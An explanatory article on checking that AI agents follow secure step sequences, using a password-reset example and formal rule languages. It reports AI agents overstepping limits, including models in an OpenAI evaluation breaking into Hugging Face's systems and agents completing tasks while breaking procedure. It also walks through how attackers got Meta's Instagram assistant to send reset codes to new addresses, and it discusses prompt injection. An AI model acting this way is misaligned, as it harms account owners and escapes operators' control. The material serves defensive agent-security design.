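# Intent validation for agentic AI: checking that a multi-step workflow follows its required secure sequence

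## What is being checked when an agent's intent is validated?

Intent validation is a family of checks on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf. An agent chooses its own steps, so two attempts at the same task can differ and nobody can approve a single script in advance. The checker instead tests whether the steps the agent took satisfy the procedure's security rules. Writers on agent security use "intent" for at least three different things, and a checker can verify only one of them from a record of the agent's steps.

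### One run of a password reset

An agent works in a loop. In the version described in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on policing what agents do, a control program gives the language model the task and the history so far, and the model returns either the next tool to use or a decision that the task is complete. A tool is an ordinary software function that looks something up or changes something, and a tool call is one request to that function, with the tool's name and its arguments. A run is one execution of the task, from the request to the close of the case, and its trace is the ordered record of the tool calls, their arguments and their results.

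Take a helpdesk agent that deals with forgotten passwords and has six tools. A customer writes in, and the run leaves this trace:

| Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | find_account (the customer's username) | account 4417; email address on record since 2023 |
| 10:02 | send_code (account 4417, address on record) | code sent |
| 10:04 | check_code (account 4417, the digits the customer typed) | correct |
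| 10:05 | reset_password (account 4417) | done |
| 10:05 | end_sessions (account 4417) | three sessions closed |
| 10:06 | notify_owner (account 4417) | message sent |

Four rules govern the procedure. The order rule allows the agent to call reset_password only after check_code succeeds. The matching rule requires that the check and the reset concern the same account, and that the code went to an address on record before the conversation began. Under the freshness rule, a successful check expires after ten minutes and covers only one reset. The follow-up rule requires both end_sessions and notify_owner to run after a reset, in either order, before the case closes.

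The trace above satisfies all four, as would a longer one in which the customer mistypes the code, the agent sends a new one, and the notice goes out before the sessions end. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) regard such variation as inseparable from the flexibility that makes agents useful, and they report runs ranging from a few steps to thousands.

The example resembles products already on the market. Harmony's product documentation page *Password reset request* describes a helpdesk agent that verifies an employee by one-time code or push notification, then resets the password without human approval. Instagram's AI-assisted account recovery has already failed. American Express' engineering post *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) identifies the general danger as one skipped or premature step in workflows where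 authentication, validation, approval and execution must happen in order.

### Whose intent?

The word "intent" is used for three different things. One is what the customer wants, presumably to get back into the account. Another is the organisation's procedure, which permits some ways of doing that and forbids others. The third is the model's aim when it picks its next call, if one is willing to say that a model has aims.

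*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), ranks three trusted sources: the organisation's policies, then the agent's role, then the developer's configuration. A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it cannot authorise what a higher one prohibits. If company policy requires a code before every reset, for example, a developer cannot authorise the agent to waive it for distressed customers. The user's intent is not part of this ranking. It may be legitimate, mistaken or malicious, and the agent's defences check it against the trusted sources.

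Discussions of a model's aim usually draw on the philosophy of action. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory paper, follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in treating an intention as a commitment to a course of action, which narrows what the agent will consider afterwards. The paper distinguishes an agent's behaviour from its intent, which is what the behaviour is directed towards.

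A trace is enough to determine whether the run stayed within the procedure, because each of the four rules refers only to calls, arguments, results and times, all of which can be recorded. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) state that their monitors (programs that read a trace and report whether it breaks the rules) neither observe nor constrain the model's reasoning. Copty and colleagues also define a breach in terms of observable behaviour. No breach has occurred if a customer claims to be the chief executive and tells the agent to skip the code, but the agent declines.

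A workflow can follow the required sequence without doing what the user wants. If a thief controls the owner's mailbox, the thief can enter the code that arrives there, and the resulting trace satisfies every rule even though the owner never wanted the action. Tiffany and colleagues list a related non-goal, which is judging whether a request accurately states the user's thoughts. A tester can avoid this problem by writing the request and so knowing its meaning in advance, but that works only in a test.

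The model's aim is even harder to determine. An agent might reset a password too early because it followed instructions planted in a support ticket, or because it misread the result of an earlier call. The two traces could be identical from the reset onwards, and both break the order rule. Some records include the text that a model produces while reasoning, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts as part of the transcript. That text is evidence about the aim and may help an investigator find the cause, but it doesn't affect whether the agent broke the order rule.

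Even that verdict needs a complete enough record. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, and checked them against general rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules could only identify risky types of action. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks against GPT-4o, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs. The recordings also lacked timestamps. With a record like that, a checker could not evaluate the freshness rule, and the order rule would flag every reset, even those done carefully.

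### The published definitions do not agree

The differences between existing definitions show up in a hard case where a customer asks for a reset and the agent resets the right account without ever checking a code.

In a 2026 post, the analyst firm Forrester defines agentic intent as the relationship among the objective someone has given the agent, the limits set on it, and the route it takes as it works. The unchecked reset counts as a failure under this definition because the agent broke a constraint on the way to the objective. Forrester also insists that a prompt is not intent, and divides intent into maker, organisational, role, user and agent layers. The agent layer is ambiguous. Forrester describes it as the action path the agent selected, which a trace can show, but opens the post by asking what the system was trying to do, which is a question about aims. The same ambiguity appears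 in its example, in which models in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forrester concludes that the intent was to satisfy the assigned objective and not to hack a company. That may well be right, but it has no bearing on whether the path was permissible.

*Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft by four Huawei engineers, defines intent more narrowly, as a declared goal that leaves out how to achieve it. The definition comes from network management, where Clemm and three co-authors set out the idea of intent-based networking in 2022. The draft treats security rules separately, as constraints, and calls any divergence between the agent's actions and the intent with its constraints "drift". It distinguishes two kinds of drift. One is a violated constraint,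 as when a reset is recorded at 10:02 and the code check only at 10:04. The other is the absence of an expected control, as when a reset has no code check at all. A monitor that only looks for suspicious events will miss the second kind.

Jiang and colleagues' document is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Anyone may submit such a working paper to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft expires on 24 December 2026. The IETF's listing for the version they posted on 3 June showed no publication stream and no intended status.

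The third definition gives the opposite result in the hard case. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *TAI3*, uses "intent integrity" to mean faithfulness to what the user truly meant. An agent should carry out a valid request correctly, reject an invalid one and ask when essential information is missing. In one example, a user wants a guest to have weekly access through a smart lock, but the lock's software does not support recurring access, so the agent grants permanent access instead. The paper's stress tests look for failures like this one. However, the paper expressly excludes policy violations, so an agent that resets the right account at the customer's request passes under this definition even if it skips the code check.

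So the term has no settled meaning, and neither does "intent drift". Copty and colleagues use it for agent behaviour that violates the trusted sources. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, uses it in *Intent Drift in the Age of Agentic AI* for a security control whose original assumption no longer holds, and gives the 2022 breach at Uber as the example. A claim that a product validates intent therefore means little until the vendor says what it compares the agent's behaviour with. For the reset, the relevant comparison is with the organisation's procedure.

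### Why permission for each call is not enough

Companies already control software through permissions, such as letting one program read the customer database and another send email. The helpdesk agent needs permission for all six of its tools because a proper reset uses all six, but the same permissions also let it call reset_password first. Its permissions are the same at 10:01 and 10:05, even though a reset is proper only once the code check succeeds. Kaptein and colleagues write, "Access control prevents action categories; it cannot prevent action sequences." Their example is an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may leak data.

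Restricting arguments as well as tools doesn't fix the approach. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that a user has told to refund whoever sent money last week. The agent has to read the transaction history to learn the right recipient and amount, so a limit fixed beforehand can't specify them. The matching rule has the same problem, because the account the agent may reset depends on which account the code check covered earlier in the same run.

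Permission systems could keep such a history, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that they are describing most implementations, not all. A reset tool could refuse to work without proof of a recent check, but the organisation would then be checking the sequence of calls rather than each call separately.

### Why the final state is not enough either

A final-state check looks only at the result of a run. Its advantages are that it catches false claims of success and leaves the agent free to reach the goal by any route. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the check looks for a reservation in the database.

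A check of the final state can miss steps done in the wrong order. For example, an agent might reset the password at 10:02, hand over access, and only then send and check a code, which turns out to be correct. The case ends with a new password, the old sessions closed and the owner notified, just as it would if the agent had checked the code first. But for a few minutes someone had a working password without having shown any right to it, and it was only by luck that this person was the owner. Passing the final-state check gives no reason to think that the agent would have treated an impostor differently. A database that stored the times of the last check and the last reset would reveal the error, but only because those times are part of the trace.

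Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success" and tried to measure how common it is. They ran three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, and found that between 27% and 78% of the successes the benchmark reported involved some violation of procedure. A language model, GPT-5, judged the violations, which include misinforming the customer as well as breaking rules about actions, so the figures are not rates of skipped identity checks. They do establish that success scores and rates of procedural compliance can differ widely. Singapore AISI (2026), reporting on a joint exercise with the Korean AI safety institute, similarly found that agents that completed their tasks often mishandled data in doing so, and recommends evaluating task completion and data handling separately.

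The obvious remedy is to check both. Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent that checks the final state for a processed refund and the transcript for a call to verify_identity. This would catch a refund made without an identity check. But the sketch lists the required calls with no field for their order, so a refund made before the identity check could still pass.

### When the check happens

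Intent can first be checked when the agent has a plan but has not yet acted. In *Agent Intent Authorization*, a practitioner's blog post, embesozzi argues that approving sensitive actions one at a time leaves out whether the agent should be doing the whole task, and proposes approving the full plan instead. A plan that puts reset_password before check_code would then be rejected before any step runs. But the plan cannot include the result of the code check, and approving the plan does not make the agent follow it. An agent that meets an unexpected error at the third step may improvise and take actions that were not approved.

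Checking each call during the run works even when the agent improvises. This requires a guard, a monitor between the agent and its tools that can block a call before it runs. If the agent proposes reset_password and the trace shows no successful check on that account in the last ten minutes, the guard blocks the call. A guard can enforce rules about order, matching and freshness, provided that every call passes through it and the trace contains the facts the rules mention.

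The follow-up rule is harder to enforce. If the agent resets the password and then stops, it proposes no further call, so the guard has nothing to refuse. Tiffany and colleagues write that their system provides what computer scientists call safety (it blocks unauthorised calls) but not liveness (it cannot make a required call happen). If closing the case is itself a call that the guard controls, the guard could refuse it until the agent calls notify_owner, but it still could not send the notice.

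A check on the finished trace can establish that the notice never went out, because the run is over. It can also apply rules that are too slow or too uncertain to justify making a customer wait during the run. But it cannot prevent anything in the run it examines. Kekatos and colleagues measured how much this delay matters, using only finished traces. Of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, their rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4%, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. A guard applying the same rules would have had a chance to stop the first two groups, though nobody reran the agents to see what they would have tried next. An alert that reached an operator just after the harmful call would have come too late to prevent that call in the 17.7%. In the reset example, the operator could still lock the account and contact the owner, but an intruder might already be inside.

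## What must happen in a secure password reset, and how did Instagram's AI-assisted recovery fail?

Each of the four rules in the reset example blocks a known way of stealing an account. Two public guides describe most of these attacks and how to defend against them. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets requirements for services that manage logins. This edition revised the parts on account recovery and on notices to account owners, according to NIST's *Change Log*. The *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives shorter advice for web developers. Neither guide is about AI agents, but an attacker can try the same tricks on an agent as on a web form.

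### The attack behind each rule

The order rule guards against the simplest attack, in which someone enters another person's username and asks for a new password. Usernames are rarely secret, so the service needs evidence that only the owner can supply before it changes anything. OWASP tells developers not to change the account until the user presents a valid token, which may be a code or a link containing one. NIST accepts several kinds of evidence: a code the owner saved at sign-up, a code the service sends during recovery, a code sent to a trusted contact, or a repeat of the original identity check. The reset example uses a code sent during recovery, so check_code must succeed before reset_password runs.

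An attacker who cannot read the owner's code can still get a code for their own account. Suppose the attacker holds account 5120 and wants account 4417. They request a code for 5120, read it in their own mailbox and give it to the agent, then ask the agent to reset the password for 4417. The trace satisfies the order rule because a successful check comes before the reset, but the attacker now has access to 4417. The matching rule prevents this by requiring the check and the reset to concern the same account. OWASP's advice to link each code to an individual user in the database addresses the same attack.

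The attacker might instead get the service to send the owner's code to the attacker's mailbox. NIST lists a closely related threat, "unauthorized binding", in which an attacker adds a login method they control to someone else's account. NIST's defence is to make people log in with an existing method before they add a new one, and to tell the owner through a separate channel when one is added.

This attack is easy to miss because a service has a legitimate reason to send codes to new addresses. When an owner registers a new recovery address, NIST requires the service to send a confirmation code there, with the same characteristics as a recovery code. Entering the confirmation code shows that the requester can read the new mailbox, whereas entering a recovery code is evidence of owning the account, because that code goes to an address the owner registered earlier. If a service accepts a confirmation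 code in place of a recovery code, anyone with an email address can take over any account.

For this reason, the matching rule requires an address that was on record before the conversation began. If the address only had to be on record when the agent sent the code, an attacker could ask the agent to add one and then ask for the code. The agent in the reset example has no tool for adding addresses, but a real helpdesk agent might. Even the stricter rule would accept an address that an attacker had added in an earlier conversation, so the procedure for adding addresses needs its own rules.

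The freshness rule exists because a code is evidence of who is asking at one moment. A customer might pass the check on a shared computer and walk away, and the next person could continue the chat. Someone might also find an unused code in a mailbox hours after it arrived. OWASP says codes should work once and expire after an appropriate period. NIST's limits are ten minutes for a code sent by text message or voice call, 24 hours for one sent by email, and 21 days for one posted within the contiguous United States.

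NIST's limits govern how long a code remains valid, while the ten-minute limit in the reset example governs the time between a successful check and the reset. An organisation could follow NIST's limits and still let a completed check authorise a reset all day. The example also allows only one reset per check, so that after the owner sets a new password, someone else still in the chat can't use the same check to change it again.

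The follow-up rule covers attacks that the other rules don't prevent. People often reset a password because they suspect a break-in, and an intruder who is already logged in may stay logged in after the password changes, until end_sessions is called. The reset example is stricter here than OWASP's guidance, which lets developers either end the sessions automatically or ask the user whether to do so. Calling notify_owner helps in the opposite case, where the intruder reset the password. Ending the sessions then logs out the real owner, who learns why from the notice.

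The notice is only useful if it reaches the owner. NIST requires a service to report every account recovery to all the notification addresses on file except postal ones. If the only non-postal address is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter. Otherwise, a thief who controlled the owner's email inbox would receive both the code and the warning about its use. In the reset example, a message to that same inbox would satisfy the follow-up rule, so a careful organisation would specify where the notice goes.

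Both guides also contain requirements that no ordering of the six tools can meet. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so NIST requires a limit on failed attempts. OWASP says the service should give the same reply whether or not an account exists, so that attackers can't use the form to find out who has one. Because the four rules cover only the sequence, a trace could satisfy them all while check_code accepted unlimited guesses. The organisation has to secure the tools separately.

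### How real procedures vary

Popular websites do not follow a common procedure that an agent could copy. Krause, Suray and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities* (2025, revised 2026), examined password updates on 111 sites from the top 402 of Tranco, a ranking of popular websites. They opened new accounts between September 2024 and February 2025, excluding sites for reasons such as requiring payment, a contract or a passport. Two researchers independently worked through each site, recording their screens and noting 32 attributes on a form. They disagreed on 6.4% of the judgements about resets and used the recordings to resolve those disagreements.

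No two sites had the same update process. Some sent a link and others a code, and some asked for several identifiers before sending anything. Of the 109 sites that offered a reset, 45 sent no notice that the password had changed, so they would have broken the follow-up rule. Only seven told the user that the reset would end all sessions. Fifty-one sites logged the user in as soon as the reset finished, which OWASP advises against because it complicates session handling.

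The figure of seven probably understates how many sites end sessions. Krause and colleagues recorded whether a site announced that all sessions would expire, so they would not have counted a site that ended them silently. The paper's discussion nevertheless treats the figure as the number of sites that end sessions. The researchers also reset only their own accounts, and their form had no entry for whether a site would accept an expired code or one issued for another account. The study therefore provides much evidence about follow-up steps but little about the order, matching and freshness rules.

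An instruction such as "reset the password securely" therefore leaves a lot open. An agent that imitated a typical website might skip the notice, as 41% of the sites with a reset process did, so an organisation that wants the notice sent has to write that requirement down.

### Six weeks at Instagram

Meta, which owns Instagram, announced an AI support assistant in December 2025, promising that it would make account recovery "faster and simpler" (Engadget, *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, 2026). Meta rolled it out in March 2026 with the power to reset passwords (The Next Web, *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, 2026). Meta's later legal notices call the account recovery system High Touch Support.

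The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists the breach as occurring on 17 April and being discovered on 31 May, 44 days later. The flaw may be older, because Engadget relays a report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March.

On the last weekend of May, instructions for the attack spread across several Telegram channels. Brian Krebs reported in Krebs on Security (2026) that attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian messages. The hackers also claimed to have taken short account names with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also names the beauty retailer Sephora as a victim.

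Meta explained the failure on 5 June in letters to state attorneys general. Its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), describes a tool that sends password reset links to locked-out users. The system should have compared the email address the requester supplied with the one on the account and rejected any mismatch. Because of a bug, it sent the link to the supplied address even when the two did not match. Anyone who knew a username could therefore receive a working reset link for someone else's account.

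The Maine listing puts the number of people affected at 20,225. Meta counted users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. It calls the count an upper bound because some of those people may have been legitimate owners recovering their own accounts. The Nebraska letter applies that caveat to the 37 users in that state, and SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) report it for the national total. Some reports, including Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), instead describe the figure as a minimum ("at least 20,225").

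However, 20,225 is an upper bound on account takeovers, and the number of improper resets could be higher. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. According to Meta, an attacker could reset the password of an account with this protection but could not then log in. Meta's total excludes these resets, but a monitor would count them as violations.

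Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication protected accounts. Engadget, citing security researchers, wrote that attackers could take over accounts that had it. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released the video said their method failed against every such account. Meta agreed with the hackers in its letter. The hackers had good reason to claim a more powerful attack, so their admission is somewhat credible, but neither their statement nor Meta's is an independent test.

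Following NIST's guidelines would have stopped these resets earlier. They require more than a single emailed code to recover an account that can use two factors. The user needs two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a login factor they still have, or a repeat of an earlier identity check. By Meta's description, Instagram required the second factor only after the password had changed.

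Meta says that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the support tool, removed the faulty code from service and cancelled the reset links that code had generated. It says it also added a security checkpoint that required authentication before anyone could use a potentially affected account, and told the owners to reset their passwords. It promised to correct the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery procedures on its other platforms. The Maine listing gives 19 June as the date for notifying users.

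It is unclear whether the attacks stopped on 31 May. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that a Meta spokesperson declared the issue resolved on Monday 1 June, but that on Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts and members of the same Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Android Authority reported that some developers claimed Meta had removed only the "Get Support" button and left the underlying software reachable. These claims are unconfirmed and contradict Meta's statement that it took the faulty code out of service the same day.

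### Did the chatbot do anything wrong?

Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Most press coverage instead describes attackers fooling a chatbot. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) cites experts who say attackers persuaded the chatbot to reset accounts. They classify the method as prompt injection, in which text given to a model makes it act against its operator's wishes.

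The most detailed evidence for the press version is a video that the attackers released. They used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to appear near the target's home town. They then opened a chat and told the assistant to link the target's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address. According to a press description quoted in Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (2026), the attacker passed the code back to the chatbot, which displayed a "Reset Password" button, and the attacker chose a new password.

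Shrivastava reports in *Meta fixes Instagram AI support flaw that let hackers take over accounts* that TechCrunch verified the code had reached the email address in the video. This makes it hard to dismiss the video as a fake, although it does not show what happened inside Meta's systems.

Meta's account and the video differ in two details. Meta describes a reset link and the video shows a code, but this hardly matters, since NIST treats a link containing a recovery code as one way of presenting the code. It matters more whether the new address was added to the account. In the video, the attacker asks the assistant to link the address to the account, while Meta's letter mentions only a reset link sent to an address that had no association with the account. The public evidence doesn't explain this difference. The attackers may have used two routes, or the assistant may have described as "linking"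 what the software handled as a simple reset request.

"Persuaded" may also be the wrong word. In the published descriptions, the attacker makes a plain request, without an elaborate story or hidden instruction, and the assistant complies. Krebs on Security describes adding an address as part of the bot's "standard password reset flow". If that is right, the attacker didn't need to get the assistant to break a rule. The experts' description fits better if Meta had told the assistant never to link an address for someone who was not logged in and it linked one anyway, but none of these accounts includes the assistant's instructions.

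It is well established that outsiders used the recovery system to reset passwords on accounts they did not own, and that the system failed to require an address the owner had registered. The model's role in the failure is still disputed. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* presents both the Telegram videos and Meta's version of events, which comes from its legal department, without deciding between them.

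### Which of the four rules failed

The dispute matters less for the rules than one might expect:

| Rule | Meta's account | The attackers' video |
|---|---|---|
| Order | held, if opening the emailed link counts as the check | held: the attacker entered a correct code before the reset |
| Matching | broken: the link went to an address not on the account | broken: the address was new in that conversation |
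| Freshness | unknown | no sign of failure: the attacker used the code in the same chat |
| Follow-up | unknown | unknown |

Both versions break the matching rule's requirement about where the code goes, but the attacker doesn't skip the check in either. Reuters reports that, according to experts, the chatbot reset credentials without independently verifying identity. That is true in the ordinary sense, but a monitor that enforced only the order rule would have detected a successful check followed by a reset and passed the run.

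The video also shows why the matching rule has to use the addresses that were on the account at the start of the conversation. If the assistant had really linked the new address before sending the code, a monitor that checked only whether the code went to an address on the account would have found no violation.

Little is known about the follow-up steps. The security researcher Jane Wong, who lost control of her Instagram accounts, said someone had changed her password without her knowledge and that she had received multiple reset requests. This might mean Instagram sent no notice of the completed reset, or that a notice arrived too late or went unread.

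### Would a better-behaved model have prevented it?

If Meta's account is correct, better decisions by the assistant probably would not have stopped the attack. An assistant could reasonably ask for the username and email address, pass both to the recovery system, and rely on that system to reject a mismatch, and the attacker would still receive the link. The assistant could have caught the error only if it could see the registered address and had some reason to repeat a comparison that other software was supposed to make. Meta does not say whether it could see that address. If the developers cited by Android Authority were right that the underlying software stayed reachable, attackers may not have needed the chatbot.

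The model's behaviour would have mattered more in the sequence the video shows, where refusing to link a new address for anyone who was not logged in would have stopped the attack. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can talk chatbots into granting access, as they have long done with human support staff. Better training might reduce this weakness.

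But an attacker can keep asking. If a model refuses the improper request 99 times in 100 and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts would not be independent, since attackers can learn which phrasing works and share it on Telegram, which would raise their chance of success.

A sensible model can also reach the wrong conclusion from false evidence. Engadget suggests that the assistant treated a user's location as a sign of identity, which would explain why the attackers used a VPN. The same misleading location might have reassured a careful human agent too.

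Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had let the model take privileged actions without equally strong access controls. His diagnosis fits both versions of the incident and is broadly consistent with Meta's planned fix. Meta says it will verify the supplied address against "existing account information" before any reset begins. If ordinary software outside the model runs this check, the result will be the same however the attacker words the request.

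Whether the repair is sufficient depends on whether attackers could get the assistant to link a new address to the account, which is still disputed. If they only supplied an unregistered address, comparing it with the account will stop them. If they could link the address first, the comparison would find a match and the reset would go ahead, unless Meta also controls who can add an address or compares against the account record from before the chat.

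## How can the permitted sequences be written down precisely?

Ordinary software can apply the four rules of the reset example only if someone states them exactly enough that applying them takes no judgement. English is often not that exact. *Bridging Imperative Process Models and Process Data Queries* (Qureshi, Rebmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that buys printer paper under a rule that checking a purchase request "must precede" approving it. The record of the purchase shows an approval and no check, yet the paper counts no violation. That is correct if "must precede" means only that the check comes first when both steps happen. If it means that every approval needs an earlier check, the purchase broke the rule. Under the first reading, an agent could reset a password without any check.

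A specification determines, for every possible trace, whether the procedure permits it. *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (Alman, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that run business processes, defines a specification in the most general sense as a set of traces. The set may be infinite, since a customer can mistype a code any number of times, so whoever writes the specification needs a finite way to describe it. They can use a list of steps, a finite automaton, the Declare language or temporal logic, which differ in how much of the procedure they can express.

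### A list of steps

The simplest description is the list find_account, send_code, check_code, reset_password, end_sessions, notify_owner. Anyone can read it, and a program can compare a trace with it line by line. But it permits only one sequence, so the program would flag a run in which the customer mistyped the code or the notice went out before the sessions ended.

Adding a list for each permitted variation quickly takes too many lists. Suppose the customer may take up to three attempts to enter the right code, the agent may or may not send a new code after each failure, and the two follow-up steps may come in either order. Covering these variations takes 14 lists, and a run with one extra find_account call would match none of them. Without a limit on attempts, no finite number of lists is enough.

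Businesses have the same trouble with flowcharts, according to Qureshi and colleagues, who write that comparing real cases with a detailed flowchart tends to overwhelm the user with deviations, many of them harmless. In the printer-paper case, the process owner had deliberately let staff skip a quality check on cheap items. Qureshi and colleagues propose starting from the flowchart and letting an analyst relax it, for example by allowing other steps between two neighbours, dropping the order between two steps, or making a step optional. For the reset, the analyst would allow other calls anywhere and drop the order between end_sessions and notify_owner. Making check_code optional would be just as easy but would defeat the order rule, so the analyst has to know which steps the security depends on.

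### States and transitions

A finite automaton can describe infinitely many sequences with a fixed amount of memory. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and event. Some states are "accepting", and a trace passes if the automaton is in one of them when the trace ends.

Two small automata express the order rule and the follow-up rule. In the table, "check" means a successful call to check_code, "reset" means a completed reset_password, and "end" and "notify" are the two follow-up calls. A dash means the state stays the same. Events not listed in the table also leave the state unchanged.

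| Rule | Current state | check | reset | end | notify | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | unchecked (start) | checked | broken | – | – | yes |
| Order | checked | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Order | broken | – | – | – | – | no |
| Follow-up | nothing owed (start) | – | both owed | – | – | yes |
| Follow-up | both owed | – | – | notice owed | sessions owed | no |
| Follow-up | notice owed | – | both owed | – | nothing owed | no |
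| Follow-up | sessions owed | – | both owed | nothing owed | – | no |

In the proper run that began at 10:01, the order automaton moves to "checked" at 10:04 and stays there. The follow-up automaton moves to "both owed" at 10:05, then to "notice owed" when the sessions end, and back to "nothing owed" at 10:06. Both finish in accepting states. If the customer had mistyped the code five times, neither automaton would have changed state, because a failed check is not one of the listed events.

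A program can run the two side by side and pass the trace only if both accept it. It could also merge them into a single automaton with six states: one before the check, four after it, and one for a broken order rule. The merged version gives the same results but is harder to read, and each added rule makes it harder still.

### Declare

Declare is a language for stating such rules without drawing any states. Pesic and van der Aalst introduced it for business processes. Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti (2015), in *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models*, describe a Declare model as a set of constraints built from ready-made templates, where anything that contradicts no constraint is possible. Four templates matter for the reset:

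- precedence(A, B): B may occur only if A has occurred before it.
- response(A, B): whenever A occurs, B must occur at some later point.
- succession(A, B): both precedence(A, B) and response(A, B) hold.
- alternate precedence(A, B): every B needs an earlier A, and between any two Bs there must be another A.

The order rule is precedence(check, reset). The follow-up rule is response(reset, end) together with response(reset, notify). No constraint relates end to notify, so the agent may take those two steps in either order. Alternate precedence(check, reset) expresses the part of the freshness rule that limits each check to one reset.

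Succession is too strong a constraint here. Succession(check, reset) would require the agent to reset the password of every customer who passed the check, even one who then remembered the old password. Succession(reset, end) would forbid the agent to end any sessions before the first reset, even though ending them first is sensible when an intruder is logged in.

Constraints can also combine into a prohibition that nobody wrote down. Suppose someone adds a rule that end_sessions may run only once per case. After one reset and its follow-up steps, a second reset would require another end_sessions, which the new rule forbids, so the rules together prohibit a second reset. Alman and colleagues describe such hidden dependencies as a well-known problem of Declare and see a benefit in writing out the implied rule, even though it doesn't change which traces pass.

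A run without any reset satisfies all of these constraints because none of them applies. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and it can make an agent look more compliant than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain one reset each, and the agent skipped the check in ten of those 50. Then 99% of runs conform to the order rule, even though a fifth of the resets were improper. Burattin and colleagues describe a violation ratio that avoids this problem by counting only the occasions on which a constraint applied.

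### Temporal logic on finite traces

Each Declare template is shorthand for a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). Computer scientists originally used this logic for programs that run forever. An agent's case ends, so it calls for the version for finite traces, which *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines. A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first step. Burattin and colleagues also use operators about the past, which suit security rules because permission usually depends on what has already happened.

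| Operator | True at the current step if |
|---|---|
| X p ("next") | there is a next step and p is true there |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p ("always") | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q ("until") | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step from now until just before that |
| Y p ("yesterday") | there is a previous step and p is true there |
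| O p ("once") | p is true now or at some earlier step |
| p S q ("since") | q is true now or was true earlier, and p has been true at every step after that, up to and including now |

The order rule becomes G(reset → O check), which means that whenever a reset happens, a successful check happened earlier. Without the backward-looking operator O, the same rule is (¬reset U check) ∨ G ¬reset, where ∨ means "or". In this form, either no reset happens until a check does, or no reset ever happens. The follow-up rule is G(reset → F end) ∧ G(reset → F notify).

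The limit of one reset per check is written G(reset → Y(¬reset S check)). At each reset, Y refers to the previous step, where the part in brackets is true if there has been a check with no reset since. A second reset after the same check makes the formula false because the first reset comes between that check and the second reset.

Formulas written for programs that never end can change meaning on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, G F notify means that notices go out infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace, G F p means only that p is true at the last step. Using G F notify to ensure that the owner hears about a reset would therefore reject a proper run that ends with end_sessions.

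Temporal logic on finite traces can express less than automata can. De Giacomo and Vardi's example is the requirement that a trace have an even number of steps, which a two-state automaton can check but no formula of this logic can express. None of the four rules needs that kind of counting. Every formula can be translated into an automaton, and De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, implemented this translation in software for monitoring business processes. A person can therefore write a rule as a template or a formula and have a program generate the state table.

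### Accounts, addresses and clocks

Nothing so far distinguishes a check on one account from a check on another. When a check on account 5120 leads to a reset of account 4417, the trace is still check, reset, end, notify, so both automata accept it.

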